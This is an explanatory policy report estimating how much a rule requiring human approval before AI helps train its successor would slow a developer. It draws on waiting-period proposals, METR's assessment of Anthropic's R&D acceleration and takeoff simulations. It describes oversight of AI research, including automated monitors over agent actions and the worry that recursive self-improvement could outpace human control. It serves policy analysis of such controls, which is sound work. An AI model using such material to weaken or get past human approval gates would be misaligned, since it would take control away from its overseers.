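# The competitive cost of requiring human approval before an AI trains its successor

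## What is human sign-off on successor training, and what would count as falling behind?

Human sign-off on successor training is a proposed rule for companies that use artificial intelligence to build better artificial intelligence. Successor training means the research, experiments and training runs through which an AI system helps produce a more capable one. Under the rule, AI systems could still write the code, propose the experiments and analyse the results, but a named person would have to approve the next step before it could go ahead, whether that step is one experiment or a whole new model.

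Supporters of human sign-off fear that AI systems that improve their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, could advance beyond people's ability to understand and control them. The usual objection is that a developer that waits for human approval will fall behind one that does not. How far it falls behind depends on when in the work the decision comes, how long it takes and what else happens in the meantime. Most of the available numbers come from simulations of fixed waiting periods, which only partly resemble sign-off.

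### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one at or near the leading edge of what AI can do. Making one takes roughly five stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Small experiments. Researchers try changes to the design, the data or the training method on small models, where failure is cheap, and keep what works.
2. Pretraining. The company combines the surviving changes into one recipe and runs it at full scale on a very large cluster of chips. The model learns by predicting huge amounts of text and other data.
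3. Further training. Examples and rewards turn the raw predictor into something that follows instructions and carries out tasks.
4. Testing. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, so testing can begin before training ends.
5. Internal use. The company puts the model to work for its own staff.

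In the fifth stage, the new model writes code and runs experiments for the next one, often before its own public release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both used recent frontier models internally before releasing them. A check that applies only at public release therefore comes too late to govern successor training.

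AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, already work across much of this chain. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own practice, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In engineering, people set the goal and Claude, Anthropic's model, finds the method. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster, and it found and confirmed the cause in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is worse than they are at choosing goals. IFP, a US think tank, counts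 choosing goals as part of "research taste", where it finds the evidence of AI progress less clear than in software engineering. So far, what remains for people is mainly deciding what is worth doing, which is also the kind of decision a sign-off rule would reserve for them.

A company can require human approval at two points in the cycle. One is before the next training run starts, when the recipe is ready and the company must decide whether to commit its chips. The other is before the company uses a finished model for research.

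Waiting for approval before training delays the new model itself, but small experiments continue, so the run that eventually starts may use a better recipe than the one that was ready. Waiting for approval before research use leaves a finished model idle while researchers continue with its predecessor. Gould and Bostock (2026) stress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this predecessor is only slightly behind (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) weighs both options and prefers requiring approval before internal use. annawang argues that blocking the next training run would tempt developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let better methods accumulate unused, setting up a larger jump once training resumed.

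Either gate comes up about once per model generation. Requiring sign-off for each experiment would add many smaller gates to the first stage, one for each experiment or training job the agents propose.

### The proposals, and what Anthropic has done

An early and much-cited statement of the principle came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, which agreed a list of "red lines" in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars any AI from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ban also covers building new systems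 of similar or greater ability.

That wording doesn't specify who approves, at which stage, how often or how fast, which is nearly everything that would determine how far a developer falls behind. "Assistance" also seems to mean more than a signature, since on a plain reading people must take part in the work. Bodkin and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the same sentence. They consider approval of AI-written output meaningless if the people approving it don't understand it. They propose audits in which the staff responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and development of that piece stops if they cannot. Sign-off in this sense takes far more staff time than clicking a button, so two rules that require the same number of approvals could slow development by very different amounts.

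Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a related rule. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation built on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years; at the other, a future model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency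 could lengthen the period substantially.

Under Amodei's other principles, companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model and each time they begin to use one internally, and the government could block either step. Lifland (2026) quotes and endorses these principles in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, would have companies wait longer before using new models for AI research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a possible rule that would allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to do this work.

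Anthropic has committed to much less than its chief executive recommends for the industry. As an experiment, it will keep each model that advances the frontier away from capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety and security work has not progressed enough by January. In the meantime, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

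Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Amodei will not extend the wait from 14 days to 60 without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. If that reading is right, the expected competitive disadvantage has already shaped the only existing voluntary rule, although no one has yet measured that disadvantage.

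### Why a waiting period is not a sign-off

A waiting period ends on a known date, and the 14-day rule itself doesn't require anyone to approve the model on day 15. Sign-off may take an hour or a year, and the reviewer may attach conditions or refuse. A developer can schedule other work more easily around a waiting period because its end date is known.

Human review, unlike a fixed waiting period, can take longer when many requests arrive at once. If ten models finish training on the same day, a 14-day rule holds each of them for 14 days. But if one reviewer must decide on all ten, the requests form a queue, and the last waits for the other nine. Review latency, the time from request to decision, therefore depends on review capacity, the number of decisions reviewers can make in a given time.

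Some of the schemes above mix sign-off with a fixed wait. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is closer to a sign-off than its 14-day wait is, because management has to be satisfied before the run can start. annawang would begin with a fixed wait of ten days, possibly rising to 90, but would let an auditor release one named checkpoint early for a specific emergency. Amodei wants the government to have a veto, under which work proceeds unless someone objects, so a slow official would not delay the developer as they would under a sign-off rule.

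A simulated wait of 60 days accurately represents human sign-off only if the reviewer always takes 60 days and always approves. The developer would fall behind by less than the simulation shows if the reviewer were quicker, and could fall behind by much more if the reviewer sometimes refused.

### Three measures of falling behind

The competitive penalty is how much later a developer that must get human sign-off reaches a given capability than an otherwise identical rival that doesn't need it. People who argue about this penalty use at least three measures, often without saying which.

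The simulations most often measure falling behind by calendar delay, the number of days by which a rule pushes back a milestone. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that fully automates AI research. The second is the later Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

A second measure is how much weaker the bound developer's best model is than a competitor's on a given date. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for overall capability, and the same index could express the gap between two companies. The gap is roughly the delay multiplied by the pace of progress, so the same delay produces a larger gap as progress quickens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by the evaluation organisation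 METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. At double the pace, a one-month delay leaves as large a gap as a two-month delay would have left before.

The third is the share of a lead over rivals that the delay uses up. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead but about an eighth of a one-year lead. Amodei reasons this way when he calls the six-week postponement "very substantial" because US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

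Whether a delay counts as falling behind can depend on how it is measured. Lifland finds that the same six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both figures can be right, because Amodei counts how late one model is, while Lifland counts how far later milestones slip, and Anthropic's research continued while the training run was on hold. Amodei's measure matters to a company that fears losing customers this winter, but Lifland's is more relevant to who reaches fully automated AI research first.

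The definition uses an identical rival to isolate the effect of the rule, but real rivals differ from it. If a law binds every US company equally, the penalty among them largely disappears, although the rule delays all of them. They would still face a penalty against developers outside the law, but it may be smaller than it looks. The AI Futures Project argues that slower US progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

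### The accounting of the penalty

Measured in days of delay to a milestone, the penalty has five parts:

$$P = k \cdot n \cdot u + q - r$$

Here $u$ is the review time per decision that doesn't overlap with other work, $n$ is the number of such decisions, and $k$ is how much compounding enlarges the delay. $q$ is the time lost because some work never gets a reviewer, and $r$ is the time saved on rework that review prevents. The formula is a rough way to keep track of these effects, since lost work and avoided rework can compound too, but most disagreements about the penalty are about one of these terms.

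Häggström offers the simplest case, supposing that six more generations of Claude separate the present from the point of no return and that each waits 14 days, for a total of 6 × 14 = 84 days. This sets $n$ at 6, $u$ at the full 14 days and $k$ at 1, and ignores the rest. The key assumption, which Häggström states explicitly, is that no progress happens during the wait and none accumulates for release afterwards.

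In practice $u$ is smaller than the wait, because research continues with the older model. As an invented example, if the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, then fourteen days with the old model produce as much as 11.2 days with the new one, and the wait sets research back by 2.8 days. Review can also overlap with other work. If a company would spend three weeks testing a model anyway, a two-week review that runs alongside the tests adds no delay. annawang's scheme allows this kind of overlap, since the developer may continue training while an earlier checkpoint is still in its waiting period.

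For sign-off per generation, the count $n$ depends on what qualifies as a new model. Lifland assumes, generously to the policy, that a 60 to 90 day wait would apply to every incremental improvement; a rule that covered only large jumps would impose the wait less often. For sign-off per experiment, $n$ counts only decisions that follow one another. A hundred experiments that each wait an hour add one hour of delay if they wait at the same time, but a hundred hours if each depends on the result of the one before.

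If the delayed model would have sped up work on its successor, the delay compounds and $k$ rises above 1. The successor then arrives even further behind schedule, which in turn delays the model after it.

A shortage of reviewers is a separate problem from slow decisions. Suppose agents propose 500 experiments a day and the reviewers can decide 200. However quick each decision is, the other 300 go unrun or join a queue that never clears. Anthropic similarly expects human review to become the bottleneck for code if people cannot review it as fast as Claude writes it. This shortage is the source of $q$, and its effect can be much larger than that of the delay on experiments that do get a decision.

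The last term favours the developer. Bodkin and colleagues note that flaws that slip from automated research into a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to train again, and may go undetected. A reviewer who stops a bad pretraining run saves the time it would have wasted. If review caught enough such errors, $r$ would exceed the other terms and the bound developer would come out ahead.

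## How much of AI research still passes through people?

A sign-off rule adds little delay at a step where a person already decides. If managers meet to decide whether to start a pretraining run, requiring one of them to sign adds only the extra time that a formal decision takes. But if an agent finishes one experiment at 2 a.m. and starts the next a minute later, the same requirement adds a wait that could last until morning. So how much the rule slows research depends partly on how much of the work people still direct. AI companies have begun to publish figures on automated research, but most of these don't measure how much people still direct.

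### What the developers disclose

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, it had reached 80% by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% by September, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The volume of code has grown even faster. Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and according to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

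Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In its August risk report, the company wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged code, but that it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The share of code Claude writes also doesn't show who makes the research decisions. Engineers direct and review that code, so the share could reach 100% while a person still chose every experiment.

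Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working with no human involvement). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

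Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, though it was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, so the estimate depends on how accurately they rate their own role.

People seldom review an AI agent's individual actions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August, according to IT之家. One automated monitor checks actions before they run, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, after which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. An experiment can involve a great many decisions, so requiring human approval for each experiment would take far fewer than a billion approvals. It would still add human review where mostly only software checks the work now.

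By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, as Popular AI explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026). An agent that spends a day on a dead end therefore counts as much as one that finds an improvement. OpenAI cautions in *Research acceleration* (2026) that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these metrics.

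OpenAI's November follow-up included success rates for its agents, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Where agents fail that often, a person has to step in anyway, so requiring formal approval would add little delay.

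### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. METR tried to measure this from inside Anthropic and published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, and they spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw metrics from pretraining and later training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR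 did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

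The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to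 benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Training is only one use of computing power, however, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's 80% gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that compute. Tadepalli models software progress as

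$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \cdot C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is compute for experiments. On this equation, doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute for experiments also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. That estimate rests on the incentive to buy compute, so the actual growth in Anthropic's experiment compute could move it either way.

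Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

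Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, slow human approval is more likely to become the bottleneck. Outsiders can't check the finding because the bottleneck analysis is redacted. That analysis would have been especially useful for estimating how much required approval would slow a developer down.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed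 that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had doubted even a fourfold gain, if that meant AI help was worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

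A large gain for researchers is nevertheless compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Suppose that they used to supply half of all progress. Doubling the total then requires them to improve three times as fast; if they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
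2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times.

That result is close to the Slack polls, but it assumes that compute for experiments did not speed up. If Tadepalli is right that it did, a smaller boost to researchers would explain the same progress. Kwa (2026) instead infers from an eightfold increase in code, at unchanged quality, that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

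At one company in one autumn, code per engineer was up more than 45-fold, researchers felt 12 times faster, and the models improved about twice as fast. These numbers can all be right because each covers more of the process than the one before, and the added steps, such as waiting for a training run, speed up less.

The share of research work that AI leads is a better guide to how much required approval would slow research than the share of code that AI writes, which hardly matters here. The share of AI-led work roughly indicates how often an approval would interrupt work that now continues without one. This measure is still imperfect, because a person who collaborates with AI on a task may not have the authority to approve it, and finding someone who does takes time.

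The speed-up determines how much progress a company loses per day of waiting. But if research continues with the previous model during the wait, the loss depends on how much faster the new model would make that research. Neither METR's estimate nor the staff figures measure this, because METR's estimate compares the present with an earlier period and the staff figures describe the total benefit of AI help.

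### The decisions people still make

OpenAI says its people still choose the research priorities, pick which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Scaling up is largely a decision about compute, because a large run occupies chips that other projects could use. People also decide when to launch such a run at Anthropic, where management postponed one until January. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

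The same division shows up in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But the sessions came from users in general, and researchers at a frontier company may delegate more.

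Anthropic has found Claude worse than skilled people at choosing goals, and a test by METR suggests the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers can easily train a model by reward when a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

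AI is taking over smaller research choices faster. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and The Next Web reports that it matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The number of choices is also growing. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more of them.

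Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. He is working from a few months of data, and the jump from under 1% to 26% in those figures may reflect the easiest tasks to hand over. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, is March 2028.

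For now, requiring human approval for each new model generation would mostly affect decisions that people already make. Requiring it for each experiment would interrupt some work that Claude already leads, and if Claude's share of the work keeps rising, the same rule will slow research more each year.

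## What would one sign-off per model generation cost?

If a developer needs one approval per model generation, the total delay is roughly the number of generations multiplied by the wait for each approval. With Häggström's count of six further generations before the point of no return, a 14-day wait adds up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation add up to between 360 and 540 days. The count is a guess, and Häggström thinks six may be a gross overestimate. With three generations, every total would halve.

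Simply adding up the waits also introduces two errors. It overstates the delay by assuming that research stops during each wait, and understates it by leaving out compounding. Working out which error is larger requires a simulation, and the main published estimates all come from the same one, the AI Futures Model.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the simulation as a way to predict when AI will reach a series of milestones, including SAR (fully automated AI research) and TED-AI (automation of nearly all white-collar work). An Automated Coder, which comes before SAR, is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence, which comes after TED-AI, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

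The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI first takes over coding and then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. Both speed up research, which improves the algorithms and so raises effective compute again. Past SAR, the AI's taste is better than any human's and research accelerates further.

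To place the first milestone, the group has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It originally relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, the group's favourite, is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group takes the part of the speed-up above 1, estimates its doubling time, and extrapolates to the level of an Automated Coder. For example, a hypothetical speed-up of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5 over three doublings.

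A waiting period changes one link in this loop. On LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define an X-month lag as a rule that lets a company use only models X months old for AI research, or AI no more capable than those. (The names belong to Lifland and a colleague, Romeo Dean.) Training goes on, but the AI that helps with research is always somewhat out of date. Stripped to essentials, if $A(t)$ is the capability of the newest model on day $t$, and $F$ is the pace of progress that a model of a given capability makes possible, a lag of $X$ days replaces

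$$\frac{dA}{dt} = F\big(A(t)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{dA}{dt} = F\big(A(t-X)\big)$$

The full simulation has many more terms, but this version shows what the cost depends on. If AI help doubles the pace of research once a year, a company working with a 60-day-old model loses about 11% of its pace. Adding up such losses all the way to a milestone gives, for short lags,

$$\text{delay} \approx X \cdot \ln\frac{F_{\text{milestone}}}{F_{\text{start}}}$$

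So the delay equals one wait if AI multiplies the pace of research by about 2.7 between the start of the rule and the milestone, and two waits if it multiplies the pace by about 7.4. For long lags the formula overstates the delay. If AI never made research faster, the wait would not delay the milestone. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for its own nine-month version, saying that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object because, on their view, the rule would have little effect.

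### What a repeated wait costs

In Lifland's simulation, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 delayed SAR by a median of about two months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development), delayed SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Gould and Bostock also ran the group's most recent takeoff model, but measured the delay to superintelligence. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

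| Repeated wait | Milestone | Delay | Days of delay per day of wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | SAR | about 2 weeks | 1.0 | Lifland |
| 14 days | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | 2.0 | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | SAR | about 2 months | 0.7 to 1.0 | Lifland |
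| 60 to 90 days | TED-AI | about 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 | Lifland |

Each day of waiting therefore delays SAR by about a day or slightly less, and the later milestones by about two days. Shorter waits cause slightly more delay per day of waiting, as expected from the formula above.

For a 60-day wait, Gould and Bostock's simulated delay is 126 days, about a third of the 360 that plain addition gives for six generations. For a 14-day wait, it is 37 days, less than half of Häggström's 84. They say the delay stays this short because the previous model is only slightly behind. By this comparison, assuming that research stops is the larger of the two errors in plain addition. That conclusion depends on the number of generations, however. Addition gives 42 days for three generations with a 14-day wait, close to the simulated 37, and 120 days for two generations with a 60-day wait, close to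 the simulated 126.

The two sets of results agree fairly well. Gould and Bostock's delays are somewhat longer than Lifland's for TED-AI, which makes sense because superintelligence comes later. But the results are not independent evidence, because both depend on the same account of how AI speeds up research and how much taste it gains. An error in that account would appear in both. Their agreement is a check on the calculation, but testing the result would require a model built on different premises.

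Gould and Bostock present their four-month figure as a criticism, because Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities, and they find that the proposed wait would not. Lifland calls the wait helpful but wants it longer. A developer worried about rivals can read the same figure as reassurance that the wait is tolerable. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

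Four months could still be a large share of the time available. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI is July 2027, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). On that timetable, a rule that began in January 2027 would lengthen the remaining six months or so to between nine and a half and eleven. An unrestricted rival starting from the same point would reach TED-AI when the bound developer still had more than a third of that time left.

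### Waiting to train or waiting to use

These delays all come from a gate on research use, which applies when a finished model starts to help with its successor. A gate before pretraining appears to cause much less delay. Lifland simulated a single six-week postponement, modelled on Anthropic's 14-day wait but three times as long, and found that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

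Part of the difference comes from what the company can do while it waits for approval. If a training run is delayed, experiments continue, so the next model arrives six weeks late but includes six more weeks of research. For six weeks staff have a weaker model than they would have had, and then for a while they have a better one. If a finished model is delayed instead, the wait doesn't improve it, because the company fixed its recipe before training began. Research then runs on an older model for as long as the rule lasts, which slows it down.

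The same effect explains annawang's objection to the training gate. Because the developer can catch up after a delay, the gate does little to hurt its competitive position, but also little to slow it down.

The rest of the difference arises because the two-to-three-day delay comes from a single postponement, whereas the figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic applies it repeatedly throughout takeoff. A fairer comparison would postpone pretraining for every generation. With Häggström's six generations, that would delay TED-AI by 12 to 18 days, before allowing for progress speeding up later, compared with about four weeks for the 14-day wait. Per day of required waiting, the training gate would then cause about a fifth to a seventh as much delay, rather than the thirtieth or less that the raw figures suggest. This is a rough extrapolation from one simulated postponement, and Lifland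 believes the model slightly underestimates even that delay. A plausible reason is that a real pretraining run occupies a cluster for a long time, so the company can't turn six weeks of better methods into a better model as soon as the wait ends.

The training gate's competitive effect also stays small only if the developer may change the recipe while waiting for approval. If a reviewer approved one exact recipe and every change needed a new decision, the developer could keep experimenting, but it would have to either train with outdated methods or request approval again. A sign-off that covered the purpose, size and safeguards of a run, and left the technical details open, would avoid this.

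The two gates may rank in the opposite order for customers. Postponing a training run delays the product, but a rule on research use need not, because the company can sell a model before its own researchers are allowed to use it. elifland and romeo distinguish these internal-only lags from uniform ones, which also apply to outside users. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require developers to release a model publicly at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. A developer under that rule would lose research time but could earn money from the model throughout the wait.

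Anthropic's plan contains both kinds of gate, and investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading is weak evidence about a cost that would build up over a year.

### What the estimates take for granted

Lifland's simulation applies the wait to every incremental improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that proposal, or under a rule of one sign-off per generation, a company could use small upgrades without approval. If those upgrades accounted for much of the progress, the actual delay would be shorter than the simulated one. A developer could also split a large advance into steps too small to need approval. annawang's scheme guards against this by comparing each new version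 with the last model to complete its wait, so a series of small steps eventually triggers another wait.

Real generations also arrive in jumps, but a company that is sometimes a whole generation behind is, on average, no further behind than one that is always 60 days behind. Suppose a new model is ready every four months and each waits two months for approval. Half of the time, staff use a model four months older than the one they could have had, and the other half they lose nothing, so the average lag is two months. Jumps therefore matter less than which improvements the rule covers.

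Lifland describes the figures for the 60 to 90 day wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions, and a median delay of two months means that half of the simulated futures had a longer one. The model's results also depend on choices that are hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted in February that a single parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the problem in August, when it introduced the method based on coding uplift. It published its November forecast in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it considered them very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

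An error in how much AI will speed up research distorts an estimate of delay more than an error in the date of a milestone, because the runs with and without the rule share the date error. ronbodkin's variant of the model shows how uncertain that speedup is. It splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which a developer can test and therefore train. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. The variant reaches TED-AI in June 2027 if the second skill improves as fast as the first, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate.

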